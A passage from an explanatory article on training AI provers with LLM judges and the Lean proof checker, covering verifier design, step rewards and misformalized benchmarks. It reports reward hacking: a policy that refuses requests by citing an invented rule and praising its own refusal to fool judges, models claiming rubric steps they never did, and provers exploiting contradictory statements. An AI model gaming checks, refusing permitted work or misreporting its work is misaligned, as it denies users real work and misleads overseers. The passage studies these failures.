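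A proof could also count as "complete and correct" despite small slips. The first problem of the 2025 olympiad concerns "sunny" lines, which are not parallel to either axis or to x + y = 0. M3's published solution includes the false claim that any three collinear points in a certain set of six lie on the line x + y = 4. The set includes (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3), which lie on x = 1. The proof still works because x = 1 is not sunny either.

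The olympiad scores are much weaker evidence about the judges that supplied the training reward. The search used M3's faster imitation judge and repeated its checks. Chen and colleagues don't compare M3 with an otherwise identical model trained using the old judge, so we can't tell from the scores how much the new judging system helped. The search also didn't always choose its best proof. On one USA olympiad problem, it found a proof worth 6 points but submitted one worth 2, which M3 had picked for its style.

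### Checking the judge's criticism

MiniMax used other companies' models as judges because its own models weren't yet good enough at checking proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a different approach, in which DeepSeek trained its own judge to list a proof's errors and then give it one of the three grades described earlier: 1, 0.5 or 0. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs of contest problems, and the judge earned

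1 − |judge's grade − expert's grade|

Under this rule, if an expert gave a proof 0, the judge could invent an error, give the proof 0 and earn the full reward. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the judge's written criticisms and used the ratings to train a second judge, which checks whether the alleged errors exist and justify the grade. DeepSeek multiplies the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, so a correct grade with an invented reason earns little or nothing.

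The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. These ratings may overstate the improvement, because the second judge both supplied the training signal and measured the result. The second judge also checks only the errors that the first judge lists, so it can reduce false accusations but can't by itself find errors that the first judge missed.

DeepSeek then used the judge to train a prover, which has to assess its own proof. Without this training, the model tended to claim success even when the judge could easily find flaws. For responses in the required format, the reward is

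0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |t − s|)

Here s is the judge's grade for the proof, t is the grade the prover gives itself, and m is the rating of the prover's self-assessment. The table shows the rewards when m is 1.

| Judge's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training rewards the prover for reporting an error only if the judge detects it too, because the formula uses the judge's grade, which may be wrong. If the judge gives a wrong proof a grade of 1, a prover that claims success gets a reward of 1.00, while one that reports a fatal error and grades itself 0 gets only 0.76.

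As the prover improves, the judge needs harder examples to learn from. DeepSeek first had people label them, then automated the labeling. The judge grades each new proof many times, and further checks test any errors it reports. If the checks confirm enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If they confirm no errors, it gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and DeepSeek reports that they agreed well with expert judgments.

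MiniMax's minimum rule lets one mistaken objection lower a proof's reward. DeepSeek's labelling procedure requires other checks to confirm the objection, so it should mark down fewer correct proofs. Both methods can fail when every check misses the same error. DeepSeek's procedure would then label the wrong proof as correct and use it to train the next judge, which could make the blind spot harder to remove.

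The finished model solved five of the six problems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results are more reliable than scores from DeepSeek's own judge.

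Like MiniMax, DeepSeek used a lot of computation. For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, or 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping when one passed all 64 checks. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed them all. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof, which suggests that training had made its self-assessments more accurate. But these results come from 24 contest problems, and they don't show how often the judge rewarded wrong proofs during training.

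### When only the verdict earns reward

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can damage its reasoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Proof-RM* when they trained judges to label proofs true or false. The judges' reasoning became repetitive and incoherent, and their accuracy eventually collapsed. The researchers suspect that some careless or garbled reasoning reached the right verdict by luck, and that training reinforced it.

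They had another model read the judge's reasoning for repetition, irrelevant text and hasty conclusions. A response with these faults earned no credit, whatever its verdict. The second model flagged only 0.6% to 2% of responses in one stretch of training, but this was enough to prevent frequent collapses. Unlike DeepSeek's second judge, this model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent but false criticism could still earn the reward.

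The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, reached 82.4% accuracy on a test labelled by human experts, up from 72.5% before training. On a separate collection of proofs, it rose from 70.2% to 81.3%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash at 82.7%. The improvement on unfamiliar proofs suggests that the judge learned more than patterns specific to its training set. However, the earlier results from Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that higher accuracy on proofs alone doesn't show that a judge checks mathematics better.

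To label the training data inexpensively, the researchers collected five verdicts in total from three LLMs on each proof and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They then grouped the proofs by source and method, had humans check samples, and dropped any group where the humans and models agreed too rarely. The final threshold was 90% agreement, so some of the 20,904 training labels are probably wrong. The filtering probably also left the hardest proofs to judge underrepresented. The researchers used the judge to choose among finished proofs but did not train a prover with it, so the results don't show whether it would stay accurate on proofs from a model trained to score well with it.

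### Outputs that fool more than one judge

An independent grader caught the M2 model's wrong proofs, but a policy can also learn to fool such a grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found this on general writing and instruction-following tasks. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained policies against these smaller judges.

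When the judges gave scores directly, the policies showed ordinary reward hacking, with their training scores approaching the maximum while their scores from the reference judge fell. Making these judges larger only delayed the hacking. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from the reference judge rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers might have taken this for a success if they had not read the responses.

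The strongest of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay about personal habits, it cited an invented rule against such essays and added an assessment praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in more than 100 responses they read. The reference judge still failed to detect the strategy after they rewrote its instructions to warn about it.

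The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each model's responses with those of a baseline in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86.2% on them, using similar tricks.

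Whether the deception carried over to the reference judge depended on how the training judge had been trained. The reasoning judges had been trained on the reference judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained them only to match its scores, the policies no longer fooled the reference judge and showed ordinary reward hacking instead. For the smaller of the two judges, agreement with the reference judge was almost the same either way (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect), so measuring agreement would not have revealed the difference. Perhaps the training judges also picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning.

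The refusal trick would probably work less well in mathematics, because a judge with a rubric and a reference solution checks for particular steps, and a refusal contains none of them. But a policy could claim to have done those steps. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models trained with rubrics increasingly claimed to meet the criteria even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and that the judge could still score them highly. By step 600 of one run, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could not distinguish between them. The M2 model's supposed check of the other tile shapes is a mathematical example of claiming a step that is missing.

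A false proof could also fool several judges without any such claim, for example by relying on a specialist result that none of them knows well. In the M2 run, much of the deception did not fool the independent grader, which gave an average of 0.55 to proofs with almost perfect training scores. But the grader's two false refutations show that it had trouble with the mathematics too, and it may have accepted some wrong proofs that a human would have rejected.

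The greatest risk is probably in using a judge that learned from the training judges. M3's faster judge was trained to reproduce the verdicts and criticisms used to set M3's rewards. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the prover and judge consistent. But if M3 learned to exploit an error in the original judges, the faster judge may have learned the same error, and its approval would be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

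## How Lean checks a proof and how models are trained on it

A proof written for Lean is code, and Lean either accepts it or reports an error. Long text, step headings and phrases like "it can be shown" earned MiniMax's M2 model high scores, but they don't help a proof pass Lean.

### One proof from text to verdict

The false claim about primes has a short refutation in Lean:

```lean
theorem not_always_prime :
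    ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The first two lines contain the formal statement. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∀ means "for every" and ℕ is the set of whole numbers from 0 upwards. The theorem is that "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" is false.

The last three lines are proof commands, called tactics. The first assumes the claim and names the assumption h, so the remaining goal is to reach a contradiction. The second applies h to the number 40, which gives h40, the assertion that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime. The third computes the sum, 1681, and shows that it is not prime, which contradicts h40.

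Tactics build a proof object, and the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, decides whether it is valid. Lean treats every statement as a type, like the types for numbers and text in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "not P" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of a contradiction. The proof object for our theorem is such a function. It takes h, applies it to 40, and combines the result with a proof that 40² + 40 + 41 is not prime.

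The kernel works out the type of each part of this object. Since h is a proof for every n, "h 40" is a proof that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime. The next part of the object needs such a proof as input, and it outputs a contradiction. The whole object therefore has the type given in the theorem, and the kernel accepts it. If a bug made a tactic build the wrong object, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it.

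An author can paste the fluent proof about primes into the file as a comment, but Lean ignores comments. To try to prove the false claim in Lean, the author has to turn every sentence into code. Lean accepts the forty calculations and the lemma about primes below 41 because they are true. The author also has to replace "the standard sieve argument" with a specific theorem, such as the one in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, that a number N above 1 is prime if no whole number from 2 up to √N divides it.

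Applying the theorem leaves the goal of showing that no such divisor exists for n² + n + 41. At n = 40, 41 is such a divisor, so the goal is false and no tactic can prove it. Lean reports an error at the step that the paragraph justified only with the word "standard". The author could add the condition n < 40, which makes the theorem true and provable.

### What acceptance certifies

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it has checked that the proof establishes the formal statement from the axioms it uses, which are statements assumed true without proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a command that prints a theorem's axioms should list at most three standard ones. Roughly, these let Lean treat statements that imply each other as equal, choose an element from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as equal after grouping them into classes.

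Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. The command "sorry" fills a gap in a proof with a placeholder so that an author can work on another part, and it appears on the list as an extra axiom. Authors can also declare their own axioms. If someone declares as an axiom that every number above 1 with no prime factor below 41 is prime, the false claim about primes follows. The kernel accepts the proof, but the list includes the new axiom.

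The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for proofs by honest authors and proofs that may be deliberately misleading. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. The strictest check uses a program called comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it again with the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems verifies solutions this way.

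People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and the checking software can have bugs. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn fellow mathematicians that a certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means".

A rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance. The theorem may be false, but the author may also have misspelled a lemma's name or skipped a step that any human reader would fill in.

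### The training loop

Lean can replace the judge in the training loop described earlier. A typical version has five steps.

1. Developers collect problems in ordinary language, and a model translates them into formal statements.
2. The policy writes several Lean proofs of each statement.
3. Lean compiles each proof, usually with a time limit.
4. A proof that Lean accepts earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.
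5. The training algorithm makes the successful proofs more likely, and the updated policy tries again.

Every proof that Lean accepts should be a valid proof of its formal statement, whereas most of the proofs an LLM judge accepts may be wrong when few attempts are correct. A policy trained against Lean can earn reward without doing the intended mathematics only if the statement is faulty, the proof uses an unwanted axiom or the software has a bug.

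Some machine-translated statements will be false, and a policy could attempt to prove them any number of times without reward, so developers can also have it try to prove each statement's negation. Proving the negation of the claim about primes takes three tactics.

The time limit creates false negatives. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) allowed 15 seconds per proof, so a correct proof that took 20 seconds to check would have counted as a failure. A more serious problem is that the policy may never prove a hard theorem, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

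### Rewarding the whole proof or each step

Lean's error messages show where a proof fails, and Kim and Yun use this to reward individual tactics. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the tactic with the error and all later tactics get a different score. The later tactics count as failures even if Lean finds no further errors in them, because they follow from an invalid step.

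The training method computes a tactic's advantage by subtracting the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. It adds this advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole proof, but only at the tactic's first token.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. For illustration, let the tactics before the first error in a rejected proof score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The table shows the advantage at the start of each tactic.

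| Tactic | Whole-proof reward only | With step rewards | With step rewards, if all eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +2.65 | +3.52 | – |
| Before the first error in a rejected proof | −0.38 | about 0 | +0.50 |
| At or after the first error | −0.38 | −0.50 | 0 |

With the whole-proof reward alone, training discourages the valid opening of a failed proof as much as the mistake that follows. Step rewards score the two separately, and they give the policy something to learn from when every attempt fails. The additive rubrics discussed earlier couldn't distinguish the valid steps from the mistake, because they gave the whole response a single score.

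Lean will accept a valid but useless step, such as a tactic that proves 2 + 2 = 4 in the middle of a proof about primes. Kim and Yun acknowledge that a tactic without errors may not help to finish the proof. In the last column of the table, such a tactic would get the same reward as an essential lemma, so a policy might learn to write harmless steps before it fails. The whole-proof reward limits this, but only on problems that the policy sometimes solves.

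Kim and Yun trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter prover and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written in a formal language, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 or 64 attempts succeeds.

| Starting model and attempts | MiniF2F before | MiniF2F after | ProofNet before | ProofNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
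| STP-Lean, 32 | 55.9% | 57.1% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| STP-Lean, 64 | 56.7% | 59.2% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, 32 | 54.9% | 56.3% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, 64 | 57.2% | 57.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The largest gain is about six of the 244 problems in MiniF2F's test set. The scores are compared with those from before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from the whole-proof reward. Kim and Yun report that adding step rewards worked better than using the whole-proof reward alone in most settings. They also tried a more conventional way of crediting each tactic for the rewards that came after it, but training became unstable.

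### From specialized provers to general agents

The best-known Lean systems of 2024 and 2025 differ mainly in when they call the checker. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, searches for a proof one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns the goals that remain, and AlphaProof chooses which branch to continue. It also learns from the proofs it finds. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

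Kimina-Prover (2025) reasons in text and then writes an entire Lean proof, and training rewards it when Lean accepts the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) is trained with the same kind of reward. Its first training examples came from a larger model that broke hard theorems into lemmas and a smaller one that proved each lemma. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, plans lemmas in ordinary language and searches for formal proofs of them. It wrote Lean proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad.

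Search can help a model after training. In Kim and Yun's comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model, solved 48.8% of MiniF2F with 64 whole-proof attempts and 55.0% with a tree search limited to 3,200 expansions. The two budgets measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show which method uses computation better. These scores, and those of the models Kim and Yun trained, are now mainly of historical interest, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached about 89% on the same benchmark in 2025, with many more attempts.

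By 2026, general-purpose models were using Lean as a tool while they worked. An agent writes part of a proof, compiles it, reads the errors and revises it. Anthropic reports that Claude also seems to use partial Lean proofs to test ideas while looking for new results, much as it uses numerical simulations.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

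Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a map of which theorems depend on which others. An agent can choose a theorem from the map and prove it without keeping the rest of the argument in memory. Humans gave only occasional mathematical guidance, such as which theorem to prove sooner.

The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument rather than the more modern proof that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been formalizing, as he explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The kernel accepts any route that establishes the statement.

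People can trust the theorem without reading the 13 million lines of its proof, which almost nobody could get through. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the comparator tool confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. That statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it in a minute. By contrast, mathematicians spent two months examining Wiles's original 1993 argument before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap.

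A written proof can leave out many details. Grigori Perelman's three papers on the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture total fewer than 70 pages, and John Morgan and Gang Tian later filled in the details in a book of more than 500 pages. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) mainly follows that book. Mathematicians and AI agents did most of the Lean work in half a month.

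### What Lean checked in the newest results

In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which every smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere. Some continuous map with a continuous inverse matches it to the ordinary sphere, but no such map is smooth in both directions.

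Lean accepted a proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, and a single exotic sphere is enough to disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the formal proof does not include the papers' argument that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, or their exact value for a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant. Human readers therefore still had to check those results.

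They also had to check the argument in the lead paper. It distinguishes the spheres using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof uses monopoles, which come from equations in physics, so an error in the lead paper would not affect the formal theorem. Morrison (2026), who helped develop the theory behind the lead paper's approach, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the approach might be nonsense without a Lean proof, and posted a plan for formalizing it.

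*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that a text search of 327,902 lines of code found no "sorry" and no added axioms, apart from a separate file that states the theorem for comparator. The theorem statement is adapted from one in Mathlib and covers smooth four-dimensional spaces that have the same basic shape as the sphere, in the sense of homotopy equivalence.

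The conditions that Go Check Yourself lists don't include compactness, which rules out spaces that run off to infinity. Such a space can't be a counterexample, because no non-compact four-dimensional manifold is homotopy equivalent to the sphere. A reader needs some topology to see this, whereas the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem requires no such knowledge.

Go Check Yourself also planned to examine the definitions used inside the proof. An odd definition there can't make the theorem false if its final statement uses only sound definitions, but it could mean that the formal proof doesn't follow the paper's argument.

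Statements about algorithms can need many more definitions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattices, the regular grids of points behind much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. According to 每日天使 (2026), in the Chinese-language analysis *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, the papers total 541 pages and Lean checked 132 main theorems. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

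Claude wrote the Lean proofs too, and 每日天使 says that whether the formal statements match the papers is still something to watch. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) agrees, and adds that a better growth rate doesn't imply a practical attack. The algorithm would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations for ML-KEM-512, one current standard. Lean can verify a theorem about how the number of operations an algorithm needs grows, but cryptographers had to work out what the theorem meant for the keys people use.

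In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers, the largest release of AI mathematics, and about 45% came with some Lean code, as Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable. If retractions were unrelated to Lean code, there would still be about a 17% chance that all three lacked it, and a higher chance if the papers shared the same mistake.

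In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results in the release, of which 42% had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to Buzzard, nobody had yet systematically checked these proofs with the tests he recommends for AI-written Lean code.

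## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the original problem. Lean may accept a correct proof of it even though the original problem remains unsolved.

Suppose a model has to translate the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and then prove it. It could submit this file:

```lean
-- n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n.
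theorem always_prime :
    ∀ n : ℕ, n < 40 → Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro n hn
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num
```

The first line is a comment, which Lean ignores. The formal statement covers only values of n below 40. The proof splits it into forty cases and checks that the resulting number is prime in each, so Lean accepts it. The file contains no "sorry" and no added axioms. But someone who read only the comment and saw that Lean accepted the proof would believe a false theorem. The comparator program described earlier wouldn't catch the problem if the trusted file contained the same limit on n.

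### How a translation changes the problem

Small changes in a formal statement can make a theorem false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful version assumes that the set is not empty, which people often leave unsaid. Another version drops that assumption and is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur.

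The remaining version, which compiles like the other two, swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y". In the real theorem, there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. The reversed version only requires that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, a 2026 audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, contains many more examples. One exercise is to show that every group with 312 elements has a special kind of subgroup linked to a prime factor p of 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so taking p = 1 and a subgroup with one element is enough to prove it.

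That omission weakened the conclusion and made the problem easier. Omitting an assumption instead makes a theorem more general, so the theorem becomes either harder to prove or false. Sometimes the omission does no harm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the translation of a linear algebra exercise for leaving out the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

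A translation can also drop half of the question. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and determining when equality holds. Several versions of the MiniF2F benchmark include only the inequality. A corrected version adds that equality holds exactly when the triangle is equilateral.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction. A problem in the CombiBench benchmark concerns an infinite string of letters whose shortest repeating period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But shifting a string by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean and no string can satisfy the requirement. A model derived the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem, without reasoning any further about strings.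 The benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

A policy could exploit this error during training. It can look for contradictory assumptions in problems on any subject, so training on enough contradictory statements might reinforce the habit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

Lean's arithmetic causes other errors. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. In the natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is 0. Division by zero also gives 0.

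One problem in the audit gives a price on day t as t² − 12t + 180, for t from 1 to 6, and asks when it equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The translation treats t as a natural number, so Lean evaluates 4 − 24 as 0 and the price becomes 180. The price is also 180 on the other five days, so no one can prove the correct answer under this translation.

Lean's Mathlib library has a similar convention for matrices, defining the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean translation of the claim that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The set containing only the zero matrix meets the translation's conditions but does not contain the identity, so the formal statement is false.

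### An audit of five benchmarks

In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues reported running automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 for defects that the software could prove. For example, the software tries to prove that the result of each subtraction of natural numbers can't fall below zero and that the divisor in each division isn't zero. It issues a warning if it can't find a proof. Other checks try small values to find a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

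Dividing the 4,833 warnings by the 10,318 problems in the 13 versions would not give an error rate. Many versions contain the same problems, and two versions have identical statements, so the software counted the same 74 warnings twice. One statement can also trigger several warnings. Some warnings are false alarms, because the software sometimes fails to recognize a condition that rules out the bad case. The researchers labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms.

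The warnings also miss many defects. None of these checks can detect that a translation has left out the second half of a question, because the remaining half may be valid mathematics on its own.

Even the 398 proven defects are of different kinds. About half appear to be axioms declared in ProverBench's problem files. A prover can cite these instead of proving the statement, but they don't show that 199 translations changed the meaning of a problem. The software found 79 counterexamples, again counting versions of the same benchmark separately.

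Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems whose formal statements no one could prove and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. The false statements had lowered both models' scores, though most of the corrected problems were still too hard for them.

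Weakened statements have the opposite effect. In tests on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark, repairing the weakened statements lowered provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound. Papers often don't specify which version of a benchmark they used, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### Erdős problem 124

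In late 2025, the AI system Aristotle autonomously proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this version was weaker than the one Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Their account relies on a December 2025 blog post by Alexeev, who had been using ChatGPT and Aristotle to formalize solutions to Erdős problems.

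Reporting this as an open problem solved by AI was misleading, because the proof, though correct, didn't answer Erdős's question. Most of the technically correct answers in Google DeepMind's Erdős project, described earlier, had the same defect.

The proof was also useful because it exposed an error in the formal statement that people had overlooked. AI systems found similar errors in the formal statements of other Erdős problems, including a missing assumption in problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in problem 480. Trying to prove a statement is a good way to test it, and a model can do this for thousands of statements.

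Both readings are fair, but the second depends on someone being surprised. People notice a trivial proof of a famous open problem, but if a policy finds an equally trivial proof of one of 100,000 machine-translated training problems, it earns a reward of 1 and probably nobody reads the proof.

### How often translations drift

Autoformalization is the machine translation of mathematics into a formal language, and some researchers call a change of meaning in the translation "drift". In a pilot study by Mohammad and Sheikh, 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis had drifted. They don't name the system and give few details, so the figure is only a rough guide.

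Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They had an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and compile its drafts, translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. It produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but two LLM judges accepted only 131 of them (57.7% of the original statements). Three human reviewers read the 67 rejected translations, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

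One of these translations concerned when a complex function has a logarithm. The original condition is about what the function does to every loop in a region, but the Lean version requires only that some loop have the right property. A loop that stays at a single point always has it, so every function satisfies the Lean condition.

Compiler feedback contributed to the problem. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With compiler feedback alone, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, from 45 to 127, but it also raised the share of compiling translations that the judges rejected from 17% to 37%. A model can often fix a compiler error by changing the mathematics.

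Newer models seem to do much better. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same statements in one attempt, without tools. About 95% of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of them, but two other models reviewed the rejections and classified only four as translation errors.

This probably understates the remaining errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and in a test against human labels the review process missed about one error in six. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewing models and was partly judging its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both translators may have seen the statements in training. Still, 19% is probably too high for the best current models on textbook theorems. Research results often need new definitions, which give a translator more chances to make mistakes.

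### Silent correction

Some systems check a proof written in ordinary language by translating each step into a formal statement and trying to prove it in Lean. This works only if a wrong step stays wrong in translation. Turning a wrong step into a true statement is called silent correction, and it can make the verifier accept a step it should reject.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports mistranslated proof steps in a university linear algebra course. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and the LeanSide system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it and reported the result. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%), but only 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%).

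In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean won't compile a statement that multiplies such matrices. The translator had been told to preserve errors, but it kept revising its code until it compiled, which repaired the student's mistake. The other main cause was vague or ambiguous wording, which the translator sometimes turned into a stronger claim than the student had made.

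The check was very reliable when the translation was right. LeanSide accepted only one of the 95 incorrect steps it translated faithfully, having misclassified that step as a known fact that needed no proof.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for silent correction on a larger scale in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Eight translators then put both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected the error. If it refuted the translation of a valid step, the translator had introduced an error. The prover sometimes did neither, so the test tends to undercount both faults.

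One step began with the equation 3^x = 5. In the valid version, the translator Kimina correctly treated x as a real number. When the researchers made the step false by changing a 45 to 51, Kimina treated x as a natural number instead. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption was impossible and any conclusion, including the false one, followed from it. This made the mistake irrelevant without correcting it.

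All four specially trained translators often turned false steps into true statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, was also the most likely to do this on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialized translators learned the habit because they were trained to produce statements that Lean can prove. The habit is dangerous when a system is checking someone else's reasoning, though it may help one that proves theorems.

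### Testing a translation

Searching for counterexamples takes little effort, and Lean can confirm any that turn up. But the search can only catch false statements. It would miss both the version of the prime theorem limited to n < 40 and the extreme value theorem with its phrases reversed, because each is true even though it isn't the intended theorem.

If a trusted Lean version of the problem exists, a developer can check a new translation against it by asking a prover to show that the two imply each other. Taken literally, this test is too easy to pass. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other because both are true, and a prover can show this by ignoring the assumption in each direction and proving the conclusion directly. A stronger prover can match more unrelated theorems this way.

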